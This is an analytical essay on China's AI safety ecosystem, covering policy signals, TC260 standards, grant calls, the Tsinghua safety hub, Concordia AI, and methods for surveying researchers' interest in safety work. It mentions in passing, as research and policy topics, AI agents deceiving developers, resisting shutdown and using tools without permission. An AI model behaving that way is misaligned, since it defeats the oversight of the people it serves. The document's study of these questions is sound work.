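China's leaders have called for safer AI more often and more specifically since 2025. Standards bodies have responded quickly, but the main research grants have been slower to respond. Two national AI programmes invited bids for about 50 projects in 2026, and only three come close to AI safety. Total public spending on safety research in China is unknown, and no known grant call is devoted to it, though some may exist.

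Since donors give the field so little, the state's choices largely determine which safety work people can do for a living.

### How a speech reaches a laboratory

The Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's 24 top officials, holds study sessions where an expert lectures and Xi Jinping speaks. Officials learn what to prioritise from the published summaries. Ministries and committees then write plans and standards, and research funders publish guides to the subjects they will pay for. University research offices pass these guides on to staff. For example, NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) is a notice inviting researchers to contact the university's grants office about a new call.

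On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI in seven years. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), the government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. Xi asked for laws, ethical guidelines, and systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He also promised tax incentives, government purchasing, finance and support for talent, but these were part of his plans for developing AI. Officials then roughly followed this division, writing rules for safety and spending money on development.

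Emergency response is the easiest of Xi's requests to trace. On 22 September 2025, five months after the session, TC260 issued guidelines on it (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*, 2025). No known grant call followed, but by spring 2026 a team at Tianjin University had published AIR, which detects incidents caused by an AI agent, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes new rules to block similar failures. Concordia AI reports that AIR succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage.

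It is fairly clear that the Politburo's request led to the standard, but there is no evidence that either prompted the Tianjin paper. Cybersecurity teams have long had procedures for handling incidents, and a researcher working on agents could easily have borrowed them.

Researchers can also respond to officials without waiting for a grant. On 5 February 2026 a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published a warning about security risks in OpenClaw, an AI agent that was spreading quickly in China. The national computer emergency response team issued another in March, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. By about April, according to AI Safety in China, Tsinghua and Ant Group had published a security framework for OpenClaw, Zeng Yi's Beijing institute had built a tool to audit it, and researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong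 and Nanjing universities had disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch.

Nobody could have applied for a grant, won it and finished the work in that time, so these teams must have used staff and money they already had. A warning from officials can therefore redirect existing researchers within weeks. Creating new posts takes longer because someone has to fund them.

### What Xi has said about loss of control

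Concordia AI reported that a Politburo meeting in February 2025, two months before the Politburo's AI session, placed AI risks under "public security", alongside disaster prevention and workplace safety. This gave officials a familiar way to handle AI, since China already has agencies and drills for floods and factory accidents. The classification did not commit them to any view on whether an AI system might resist human control.

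At a Politburo session in January 2026, Xi raised loss of control as a risk of future technologies in general. In July he told the World AI Conference that safeguards against it must improve faster. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She notes that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them.

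Arcesati doubts that the speech proves concern about alignment. An essay published a day earlier in the Party's leading theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. On that reading, a study of whether schoolchildren rely too much on chatbots would serve Xi's purpose just as well as a study of deceptive models.

In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects stricter rules and more testing of models' capabilities before release. More testing would probably create work for evaluators sooner than any grant could, because companies would need the results to launch their products.

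### TC260's framework and Zhou Bowen's working group

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, two months after the Party leadership had called for an AI safety supervision system. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a briefing from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, version 2.0 kept the earlier structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them. In the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) reports that the preface attributes the update to AI breakthroughs "beyond expectation".

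The framework isn't binding. The Carnegie Endowment considers it useful mainly as a sign of how China's policy community thinks and which standards may come next. The framework pairs each type of risk with technical countermeasures, so a researcher can use it as a list of problems the state wants solved. TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026, too recently to have affected any of the papers or grants discussed here.

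Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0 of the framework, argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy by updating the framework each year. It also suggests that academic debate has had limited effect on policy. This second point has been less convincing since March 2026, when TC260 put a laboratory director in charge of its AI safety standards.

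TC260 announced its AI safety working group (WG9) on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group on emerging technologies had handled AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and his four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Three of the four bodies deal mainly with security.

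At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results. Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year:

- grading AI applications by security level
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human companions
- the safety of agents
- guardrails, meaning filters and other limits placed around a model
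- data security and personal information

Agent safety and guardrails are the items on the list closest to frontier safety. An engineer who wanted to study deceptive models would find little there to cite in a grant application, despite Zhou's opening remarks.

TC260's next major document on agents, a 90-page report published in spring 2026, had a similar balance. It identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats were practical, such as leaked data and agents using tools without permission. But the report also covered limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and loss-of-control researchers could help write those parts.

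Membership of the working group gives researchers influence but not necessarily pay. Concordia AI has joined WG9, which gives its staff a formal route into Chinese standards, but no public budget for WG9's research is known. Zhou's position is more valuable, because he can direct his laboratory's staff towards tests that may later become national standards. This could also cause a conflict of interest. Asia Society points out that his laboratory builds its own models and might one day evaluate its competitors' models. It also finds little public sign that the laboratory has legal authority to demand access to those models before release.

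### Ethics review

The ethics review rules of April 2026, which require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees, affect far more institutions than TC260's standards do. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that exception. An institution can pay an outside service centre to do the review instead. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts, and the same centre cannot do both reviews of one project.

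Some of this could become paid work. CAICT and an electronics standards institute plan to write standards for assessing ethical risks and for reviewers' technical skills, and CAICT may set up a service centre. These jobs would suit people with backgrounds in law, policy or medical ethics, though reviewers judging experiments on self-copying models would also need to understand frontier risks.

The rules might also slow down some safety research. Researchers who study dangerous abilities in AI models have to elicit them, and a committee with no experience of the field might see a jailbreak study as a hazard rather than as safety research. The effect depends largely on how the supporting standards define a high-risk project.

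### What the 2026 grant calls pay for

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, runs a programme on explainable and generalisable AI. Its aims include making deep learning more robust and interpretable, which safety researchers also work on. But none of the 11 topics funded in the 2026 round is about safety or alignment, according to the programme's guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026).

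Most of the topics apply AI to science and engineering, including the design of fusion reactors, enzymes that survive extreme conditions, and aircraft and rocket engines. Two are closer to safety. One covers how large networks learn, including why they come to rely more on memory or reasoning, which could help researchers who study how models work internally. The other covers AI systems that simulate the physical world, including how to estimate uncertainty and plan within risk limits.

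The NSFC planned to fund about five projects at around 2 million yuan each and about four at 3 to 5 million, all for three years. Direct costs for the whole round would total about 22 to 30 million yuan ($3–4 million). The 2025 round had a similar emphasis. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), translated into English by Georgetown University, covers large models, brain-inspired AI and uses in physics, health and materials. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) interprets the latest call as part of a long-term strategy to build AI into scientific research.

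The second programme, the national major project on next-generation AI, opened its first 2026 call in June. It offered up to 43 two-year projects, according to its guide, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026).

| Task | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents for scientific research | Up to 18 |
| Tools and datasets for particular sciences | 10 |
| Collecting data from major research facilities | Up to 10 |
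| Storage systems for scientific data | 1 |
| Software for moving scientific programs to Chinese chips | 1 |
| Detecting and correcting scientific hallucinations, and "mechanism alignment" | 3 |

The last task belongs to a strand on making AI "safe and trustworthy" for scientific discovery, where "alignment" means making a model's reasoning fit the laws and causal mechanisms of science. The three teams will compete on the same task. They must build tools that catch at least 90% of fake citations, identify experiments that couldn't be carried out, and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%. They must also deal with attackers who tamper with a model's external tools.

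A keyword search for "alignment" or "trustworthy" would classify these as safety grants, and they would probably also meet ETO's broad definition of safety research. But they have little to do with whether a model might deceive its makers, and Concordia would probably count a resulting paper only if the team presented it as work on a severe risk.

The guide gives no budget for any task, but requires teams to raise at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the state. That favours large institutions with wealthy partners. Companies are also more likely to pay for reliable scientific software than for research on a danger that may never affect their products.

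Both programmes also favour established researchers. Applicants to the NSFC programme need a senior professional title, and graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and people without an eligible employer can't lead a project. Someone who left a company to study loss of control independently couldn't apply and would have to persuade a professor to include them.

### Money that doesn't carry the name

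These calls don't show how much the state spends on safety overall. The NSFC allocated 37.07 billion yuan to 58,800 projects in all fields in 2025 (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*), and the explainable AI round is worth less than 0.1% of that amount. Most NSFC projects come from general schemes in which researchers propose their own subjects. The number of projects in one scheme for young researchers rose by half in 2026 (Jin, *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*). A young professor could use such a grant to study jailbreaks even if the NSFC never announced a safety programme.

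A rough calculation suggests that this general money matters more than the named programmes. If a full-time year of safety research costs 300,000 yuan, a low figure because students do much of the work, the 470 full-time equivalents estimated for mid-2026 would cost about 140 million yuan a year. The NSFC round provides at most 10 million a year, nearly all of it for other subjects. University salaries, student stipends, general grants and state laboratory budgets must be paying for most of the field.

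City governments seem to support safety in the same indirect way. Shanghai and Beijing help fund their state-backed laboratories, but neither is known to publish how much of that money goes to safety. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 World AI Conference for Asia Society, writes that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A safety laboratory employs few people and brings in little tax, so a mayor would have to value it for its discoveries or for helping to prevent disorder. A mayor concerned about disorder would favour research on fraud and harmful content.

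### Did the signals cause the growth in papers?

The timing offers little evidence that Politburo signals drove the growth in safety research. Output was already growing fast before the April 2025 session, and growth has since slowed, with no obvious jump to attribute to the signals. The slowdown doesn't show that the signals failed, because growth usually slows as a field gets larger.

Grants from the 2026 NSFC round came too late to fund the papers that Concordia counted in April 2026, which must have relied on older grants or other money. Applications closed in March 2026, and the projects run from January 2027 to December 2029. Even if the Politburo session had inspired every topic in that round, the first papers would appear almost two years after the session.

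Official signals have also become so frequent that any rise in safety papers will come shortly after one. Since July 2024, hardly any six-month period has passed without a Party statement on AI safety, a new TC260 document or a new set of rules.

Progress in AI may have caused both trends. Concordia suggests that the Politburo's interest in 2025 could reflect the success of DeepSeek, and TC260 attributed version 2.0 to faster progress in AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues similarly in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. Better Chinese models would also have given researchers more to test.

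Researchers can also influence officials. Scientists such as Zhou and Zeng were working on these risks before Xi mentioned them, and professors advise the government. If they helped put loss of control into official speeches, the papers contributed to the signal.

Political support probably still has some effect, because it makes a subject safer to choose and easier to justify to a dean. The strongest evidence is OpenClaw, which several institutions worked on soon after official warnings, but its popularity would have attracted some security researchers without any warning.

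### Content control or severe risks?

Official interest in safety could increase the number of researchers without producing much work on severe risks. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" means security and control of information. He thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win much support from Chinese officials, and that cooperation against criminals who misuse AI is more promising. WG9's priorities and the makeup of its leadership fit his account.

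Methods developed for safety can also serve political control. In April 2025 researchers at Beijing Foreign Studies University examined which neurons in a language model become active when it expresses "core socialist values" such as patriotism and harmony. They then switched some off to see how the model's support for those values changed. Their method resembles mechanistic interpretability, which Western researchers hope to use to detect deception. A government that wanted politically reliable chatbots would have good reason to fund such work.

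Paul Triolo, who also reported on the conference for Asia Society, considers Xi's comments groundbreaking and thinks the older emphasis on social stability is beginning to change. Several official documents support his view. In February 2026 CAICT widened its AI safety benchmark, which it had narrowed the previous year, to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

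In early 2026, a group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also proposed requiring developers of foundation models to monitor for catastrophic loss of control. The proposal is not a government draft, and state media published two articles that April opposing the passage of a comprehensive AI law for now.

Testing practice lags behind these texts. The test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark, and its first results were for agents that run on phones and other devices. If CAICT starts to test models for deception routinely, it will need people who can run the tests, and companies will want staff who can prepare for them. Routine testing would be better evidence that policy favours frontier safety than another mention in a speech.

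The sceptics are right about most of the work that government rules currently require. Triolo is right that severe risks are now an officially accepted subject, which gives some protection to researchers who already care about them. But even after Xi's speech, it is still unclear which government programme would fund a graduate to work on loss of control for three years.

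## Which programmes recruit and train safety researchers?

Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in July 2026 that plans to host visiting researchers and pay for its own students to work at similar centres abroad. Concordia AI has been building the field for longer and now works mainly through forums, reports and a newsletter. Both can introduce people who are already curious about AI safety to others who work on it. It is harder to tell how many people they bring into the field, because attendance figures include many who were already interested.

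### The hub at Tsinghua

Tsinghua University announced on 21 July that it had launched the 清智人工智能安全枢纽, or Qingzhi AI Safety Hub, and held an international symposium on AI safety alongside the ceremony. Nathan Labenz, who attended the launch, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that several speakers wanted the hub to become like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which both bring safety researchers from different organisations together in one place. The word *anquan* (安全) in the hub's name can mean either "safety" or "security", but the comparison with Constellation and LISA suggests that "safety" is the right translation.

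The hub belongs to Tsinghua's College of AI and has five founding board members, including the European professor who is moving to Beijing. It will invite researchers from abroad to apply for residencies and fund Tsinghua students to visit hubs in other countries, including Constellation and LISA. The founders counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and want theirs to be among the best.

A few months at LISA could matter a lot to a doctoral student whose supervisor treats safety as a sideline. The student would be among people who work on safety full-time, which might lead to a joint paper or a second adviser. Foreign residents could do something similar for students who stay in Beijing.

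Neither scheme has an obvious place for a graduate of another Chinese university, or for an engineer who wants to leave a company to study loss of control over AI. The founders are looking for foreign residents, and they will spend the travel money on Tsinghua students. Outsiders may be welcome at the hub's events but would need a salary from elsewhere.

Language could also limit what the residents and students learn from each other. Some speeches at the launch were in English and others in Chinese, with simultaneous interpretation. Labenz found the interpretation of panel discussions in China rough, and he could hardly follow one panel. A visitor who speaks no Chinese would have the same trouble with informal conversation, which is one of the main reasons to share a building.

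The organisers said the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university. Labenz guessed that it was philanthropic, but said he didn't entirely understand the source. If a Chinese donor paid, the hub is an exception to Corvino's account of donors who ignore AI safety. If a foreign donor paid, the law on foreign non-profits would lead them to choose a host like Tsinghua. Either way, the hub is part of a university, so it adds to the academic route without creating an independent one.

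Tsinghua has another hub with a similar name. I-AIIG's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026) announces a hub for ethical and responsible AI, which opened in April at Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). The hub aims to connect research, policy and practice. It is closer to responsible AI than to frontier safety, so the two hubs should be kept separate in a count of Tsinghua's safety programmes.

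### Concordia AI

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview with him, describes it as a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance worldwide. A social enterprise pursues a public purpose but can also earn income, which would be useful in a country where few donors support this work. The label doesn't show how much of Concordia's money is earned rather than given.

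When Lao Mein wrote about Concordia in 2023, it worked only on getting other people into AI safety. It now also tests models, tracks Chinese research and helps write standards. Four people, including Tse, wrote the 2026 edition of its report on AI safety in China. Concordia is therefore a small employer as well as a recruiter, with work for people who can analyse policy or evaluate models.

Concordia AI's newsletter now comes out roughly fortnightly. The four numbered issues published between 10 September and 29 October 2026 covered subjects including China's export controls on AI, the talks with the United States, ByteDance's new safety department and funding for AI safety. A Chinese student could use it to find out which companies are starting to hire, but it is in English and explains Chinese policy to outsiders, so it probably does more to inform foreigners than to recruit people in China.

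Concordia reaches Chinese researchers more directly through its forums. It held one on AI safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) and another on "frontier and agentic" AI safety at the 2026 conference. The 2026 speakers included Zhou Bowen, Xue and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They discussed open-weight models, AI that improves itself, and international governance.

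The emphasis on agents fits what Labenz heard throughout his trip. People in China usually told him they were interested in safety because AI had gone from answering questions to taking actions, and robots would soon act in the physical world too. He also found Chinese safety work less speculative than Western work and more concerned with reliability and protecting minors. Engineers can accept this case for safety without believing any forecast about superintelligence, so it is probably a better way to recruit them than an argument about extinction.

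### What a student can get from a conference

WAIC has become the main meeting place for this field in China, with workshops, policy dialogues and side events around the official programme. IT Home (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reports that four Turing Award winners attended CnAISDA's 2025 plenary session on AI development and safety. A year later, two events linked to Tsinghua took place on the same day. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes an open discussion of global governance, and its *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a private discussion of testing, standards and cooperation.

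| Event at WAIC | Organiser | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary on AI development and safety, 26 July 2025 | CnAISDA | Four Turing Award winners and more than 20 other experts |
| Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, July 2026 | Concordia AI | Speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Xue |
| Forum on global AI governance, 18 July 2026 | I-AIIG and two partners | More than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society |
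| Closed-door dialogue on frontier safety and critical infrastructure, 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA, with Tsinghua institutes among its co-hosts | Invited participants |

The same senior people appear at several of these events, so adding up attendance would count some people more than once. Bengio was at CnAISDA's plenary in 2025 and Concordia's forum in 2026. Xue spoke at Concordia's forum, and his institute ran another. Many of the 300 people at the governance forum attended as part of their job, to represent an organisation.

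Younger researchers have less access to the private meetings. Organisers kept Labenz out of some closed-door sessions because they thought other participants would feel more comfortable without someone known mainly for a podcast. A first-year doctoral student would presumably be just as unlikely to be invited. The public sessions are more useful to students, who can hear about unpublished work and approach possible supervisors there. The safety forums at the Beijing Academy's annual conference have offered similar opportunities.

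A student who meets a supervisor this way may then join a laboratory that trains safety researchers as part of its normal work. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from a British careers charity, says that the Shanghai AI Lab and Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab publish on frontier systems and the risks of AGI. It also reports that more organisations are doing promising work in and with China than when its earlier guide came out in February 2018. Through doctoral study, laboratories like these probably train more people than any conference does.

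### Online groups and translated ideas

Early attempts to build a Chinese safety community modelled on the Western one seem to have reached few people in China. In 2023, Lao Mein looked through Chinese forums for effective altruism, AI safety and the related rationalist movement, and found that most members were expatriates or lived outside China. Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. Lao Mein begged readers never to carry out one proposal, which was to translate a Harry Potter story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer whose work drew many early Western safety researchers into the field.

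This was one person's impression, but it suggests that the membership of such groups is a poor measure of interest in China. Members could include a Chinese student in London, who doesn't count as a researcher in China under the place-of-work definition, and a British teacher in Beijing, who isn't an AI researcher.

Chinese scientists have learned about the Western literature in other ways. Huang Tiejun's 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Managers at one large technology company told Labenz that they had an AI agent that surveys American discussion of AI safety and sends them a daily report. People at that company don't need a reading group to learn what American researchers worry about, but programmes can also offer them supervision, time away from other work, and colleagues who share the interest.

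In *dorms for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who lives between London and Beijing argues that AI safety lacks people because of bottlenecks in the routes into the field, not a lack of talent. The writer thinks China needs a central hub like those in London and San Francisco. The writer doesn't see people flocking to Concordia, Zeng Yi's Beijing institute or a group called OCASC, and wonders whether they are too new.

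The Tsinghua hub could become the centre that the field lacks, but it can help only with the first step into safety work, by introducing interested engineers to the right people in Beijing. The engineers will still need jobs. If Corvino is right about how few posts there are, a successful hub would mostly increase competition for them. It could still be worth having, since a donor or ministry may find it easier to fund a group of well-trained people without jobs than an idea.

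### Going abroad and coming back

Tsinghua students have other ways to go abroad besides its exchange scheme. In the week the hub was announced, Tsinghua also reported that its leaders had visited Switzerland to promote cooperation on AI, and that it had held a seminar on joint research with the National University of Singapore. Neither headline mentions safety, but a student on a general exchange could still choose a safety researcher as host.

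Singapore is a natural meeting point for Chinese and Western safety researchers. SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore, lists 111 participants. They include Lu Chaochao, who leads work on safe AI at the Shanghai AI Lab; Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at Tsinghua; OpenAI's head of safety systems; and Miro Plueckebaum, the founder of the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Speakers at the Tsinghua launch named the Singapore hub as one of the leading hubs.

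Visas may decide which of these routes a student can use. In February 2024, China and Singapore began letting each other's citizens visit visa-free for up to 30 days, which is long enough for a conference but not for a research residency. American rules have been much stricter. In May 2020, Presidential Proclamation 10043 barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy from getting student and exchange visas.

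The proclamation exempted people whose field would not contribute to that strategy. But AI has military uses, so someone who wanted to study deceptive AI in Berkeley could be refused because of where they had studied before. Under such rules, a researcher from the Peng Cheng Lab, which has close military links, would be more likely to have trouble than one from a university without them. Some of the best-qualified Chinese applicants may therefore be unable to take up fellowships that are formally open to them.

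Students may also worry about how people at home will see a stay at a Western safety organisation. Labenz was told that some people suspect AI safety is a Western ploy against China, but he met nobody who thought so, and he expects the suspicion to fade as dangerous capabilities become more obvious. Until then, the Tsinghua hub may help, because students sent to Berkeley by China's best-known university have an official reason for going.

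Students on a university exchange are also more likely to return than people who emigrate for a job, since most will have a degree to finish. Where they choose to work after graduation is a better test of whether exchanges lead to emigration. A student who has made friends and published papers in London may well look for work there, especially if there are few safety posts in China.

### Why attendance overstates the effect

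Suppose the hub sends 20 students abroad, and 15 of them work on AI safety two years later. It would be tempting to credit the hub with 15 researchers. But it would probably choose students who had already written safety papers, and 12 of the 20 might have stayed in the field without it. The number it added is the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway:

People added = participants × (share in the field afterwards − share who would have been there anyway)

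In this example that is 20 × (75% − 60%), or three people. China could even end up with fewer safety researchers. If four of the 15 took jobs abroad, 11 would remain, one fewer than if the hub had sent nobody and all 12 had stayed. The programme could still have improved their research or helped the world as a whole.

Labenz similarly credits Western visitors with spreading safety ideas in China, but he thinks much of the convergence would have happened without them, because researchers in both countries are building the same technology and running into the same problems.

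Applications would be better evidence of interest than attendance, because they take effort and include people whom the programme turns away. The number of applications per place can mislead, though. If 60 qualified people apply, there are ten for each place when the programme has six places but two when it has 30, although interest is the same. The number of qualified applicants is more useful, as long as each person is counted once, even if they apply to two programmes.

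What a programme offers also affects who applies. Some students would apply for a funded stay in Berkeley on any subject, because they want to live in California or improve their chances of getting an American job. A training programme in Beijing with a modest stipend would attract fewer such people, so 50 applications for it might be stronger evidence of interest in safety than 100 for the Berkeley one.

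The hub's own application figures also need careful handling because they won't represent Chinese researchers as a whole. Applications for its residencies will mostly show how many foreigners want to work in Beijing. Applications for its travel money will come only from Tsinghua, whose students have more contact with safety research than most. Even if 5% of Tsinghua's doctoral students in AI applied, the share at a university with no well-known safety professor could be far lower.

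## How could the number be measured properly?

A survey could estimate how many AI researchers in China would work on safety by asking a random sample of them to choose between specific jobs. About 460 answers would be enough if people who care about safety were no more likely to reply than their colleagues. They probably would be more likely to reply, which would distort the result more than a small sample would.

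### Whom to ask

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey draws its sample. For researchers who publish, the organisers could build one by collecting recent papers from the main AI conferences and keeping the authors who listed a mainland Chinese employer, then pick names from it at random. Zhang and colleagues built their list from two such conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and warn that this gives too little weight to company researchers who work on products.

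The choice of conferences also affects which kind of safety the survey covers. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the AI Impacts survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. A study of responsible AI in China should include them, but a study of frontier safety could leave them out.

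Preprints cover more people than conferences do. O’Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 authors on 43,325 papers, and chose preprints partly because company researchers use them too. Even so, 77% of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

The survey would need a separate list of engineers who never publish, and no public one exists. The organisers could draw companies at random from the CAC's register of AI services and ask each to invite a random selection of its technical staff. Colleagues tend to think alike, so ten answers from one company provide less information than ten from different companies. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per company and ρ measures how alike colleagues' answers are. With ten answers per company and a ρ of 0.05, the survey would need 45% more answers than a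 simple random sample.

### How many answers are enough

The number of answers needed from a simple random sample is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the true share of people who would choose safety work, e is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If half of researchers would choose safety work, an estimate within 5 points needs 385 answers. But if the true share is near 5%, an error of 5 points could make it look like either zero or 10%. An error of 2 points is more useful in that case, and it takes 457 answers.

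The number of people a survey needs to invite depends on what share of them reply. Zhang and colleagues got answers from 17% of the people they invited in 2019. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% in 2024, but they counted everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 of the 99,516 people they invited, or 5.3%, finished it.

| True share and accepted error | Answers needed | Invitations if 17% reply | Invitations if 5.3% reply |
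|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, within 5 points | 385 | About 2,300 | About 7,200 |
| 5%, within 2 points | 457 | About 2,700 | About 8,600 |

Planning for the lower response rate would be safer, but it would mean inviting about half of the 15,000 to 19,000 AI authors who probably work in China. That is feasible, though repeating the survey often would annoy people. If 5% of 457 respondents chose safety, that would be only about 23 people, too few to compare students with professors. Separate estimates for authors and engineers would need 457 responses from each group.

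### Why interested people answer more often

A researcher who cares about AI safety is more likely to open an email about it and complete a 15-minute survey. Suppose 5% of 10,000 invited researchers would choose safety work, and 30% of them reply, while only 15% of the others do. The survey would receive 150 answers from interested people and 1,425 from others, giving a share of 9.5%, almost twice the true one. Inviting 100,000 people would reduce the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged.

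The people who reply also differ in other ways. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were more likely to be academics and had published less influential work than those who didn't reply. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

Recruitment can have a similar effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9% of them safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship whose members Field had specifically invited. This was reasonable for comparing safety researchers with other experts, but the 9% doesn't measure how common safety researchers are.

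Inviting people to a survey on "careers in AI research", with safety as one of several subjects, would reduce the problem. Paying respondents would also help, because it gives people who are indifferent to safety a reason to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment.

The organisers could also check for bias, because they would already know which of the invited authors had published on safety. If 10% of those invited had done so but 20% of respondents had, safety authors would be overrepresented, and the organisers could give their answers half the weight. This wouldn't correct for bias among interested people who had never published on safety, whom a study of latent interest most needs to find. The best check for them is to follow up with perhaps 200 people who didn't reply, by phone or through a colleague, and see whether their answers differ from the other respondents'.

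### How to ask about *anquan*

A question about "AI *anquan*" would be nearly useless by itself, because respondents might think of censorship, hacking or loss of control. An English definition can be just as vague. The broad definition Zhang and colleagues used would also cover a chatbot that follows its company's list of banned topics.

Describing tasks would be clearer. The questionnaire could ask how much time respondents spent last year on each of the following, and how much they would like to spend:

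- stopping a chatbot from producing content that regulations forbid
- protecting a model's files and users' data from theft
- testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon
- testing whether an AI agent deceives its developers or resists being shut down

The organisers could then add up the tasks that fit their definition, and others could add them up differently. The organisers should also avoid jargon, because someone can want to study whether agents resist shutdown without knowing the term "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation. In Field's survey, 63% of experts had never heard of the term or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the 63%.)

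An open question should come before any mention of safety, such as "What would you most like to work on over the next five years?" The number of people who bring up safety unprompted would be a good minimum estimate of strong interest. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 open answers by hand because software that grouped them by topic had proved unhelpful. If the answers were in Chinese, readers would also have to work out what each respondent meant by *anquan*, so two people should classify every answer independently.

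### Would you take this job at this salary?

Respondents can agree that safety is important without giving anything up. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Support also falls when the question involves a sacrifice, as it did when Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of autonomous weapons about resigning.

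A choice between two jobs makes the sacrifice explicit. The salaries here are only illustrative.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Making a language model better at coding | Testing whether AI agents resist being shut down |
| Employer | Large, well-known company | New research institute |
| Salary | 600,000 yuan a year | 500,000 yuan a year |

Each respondent would answer about eight questions, choosing each time between job A, job B and their present job. The survey software would randomly vary the work, employer and salary. Some questions would offer content control and research on loss of control at the same salary, to show how many people want each.

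A statistical model then estimates how much each feature matters. Suppose it gives a job 0.5 points for every 100,000 yuan of salary, 0.8 for a well-known employer and 0.4 for work on loss of control. Job A scores 3.8 and Job B scores 2.9. In a logit model, the standard model for such choices, the share of people who prefer B to A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of A − score of B))

which is 29%. If B offered the same salary and prestige as A, 60% would prefer it. A survey that asked only about the original pair would make safety look unpopular, although most respondents liked the subject and disliked the pay cut and the unknown employer. The subject is worth 0.4 ÷ 0.5 × 100,000, or 80,000 yuan a year, to the average respondent.

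That average could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers safety work, or that a few people would give up a great deal for it. Each person's eight answers help distinguish these cases. Latent interest is the share who would leave their present job for the safety job at normal pay and prestige. If it were 8%, and 17,000 AI authors worked in China, 1,360 of them would be available for safety work, minus any who already do it full-time.

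People give up hypothetical pay more readily than real pay, so these answers would probably overstate interest. The survey could end with a link to real safety vacancies, and its organizers could count how many respondents open it.

### What the AI Impacts dispute teaches

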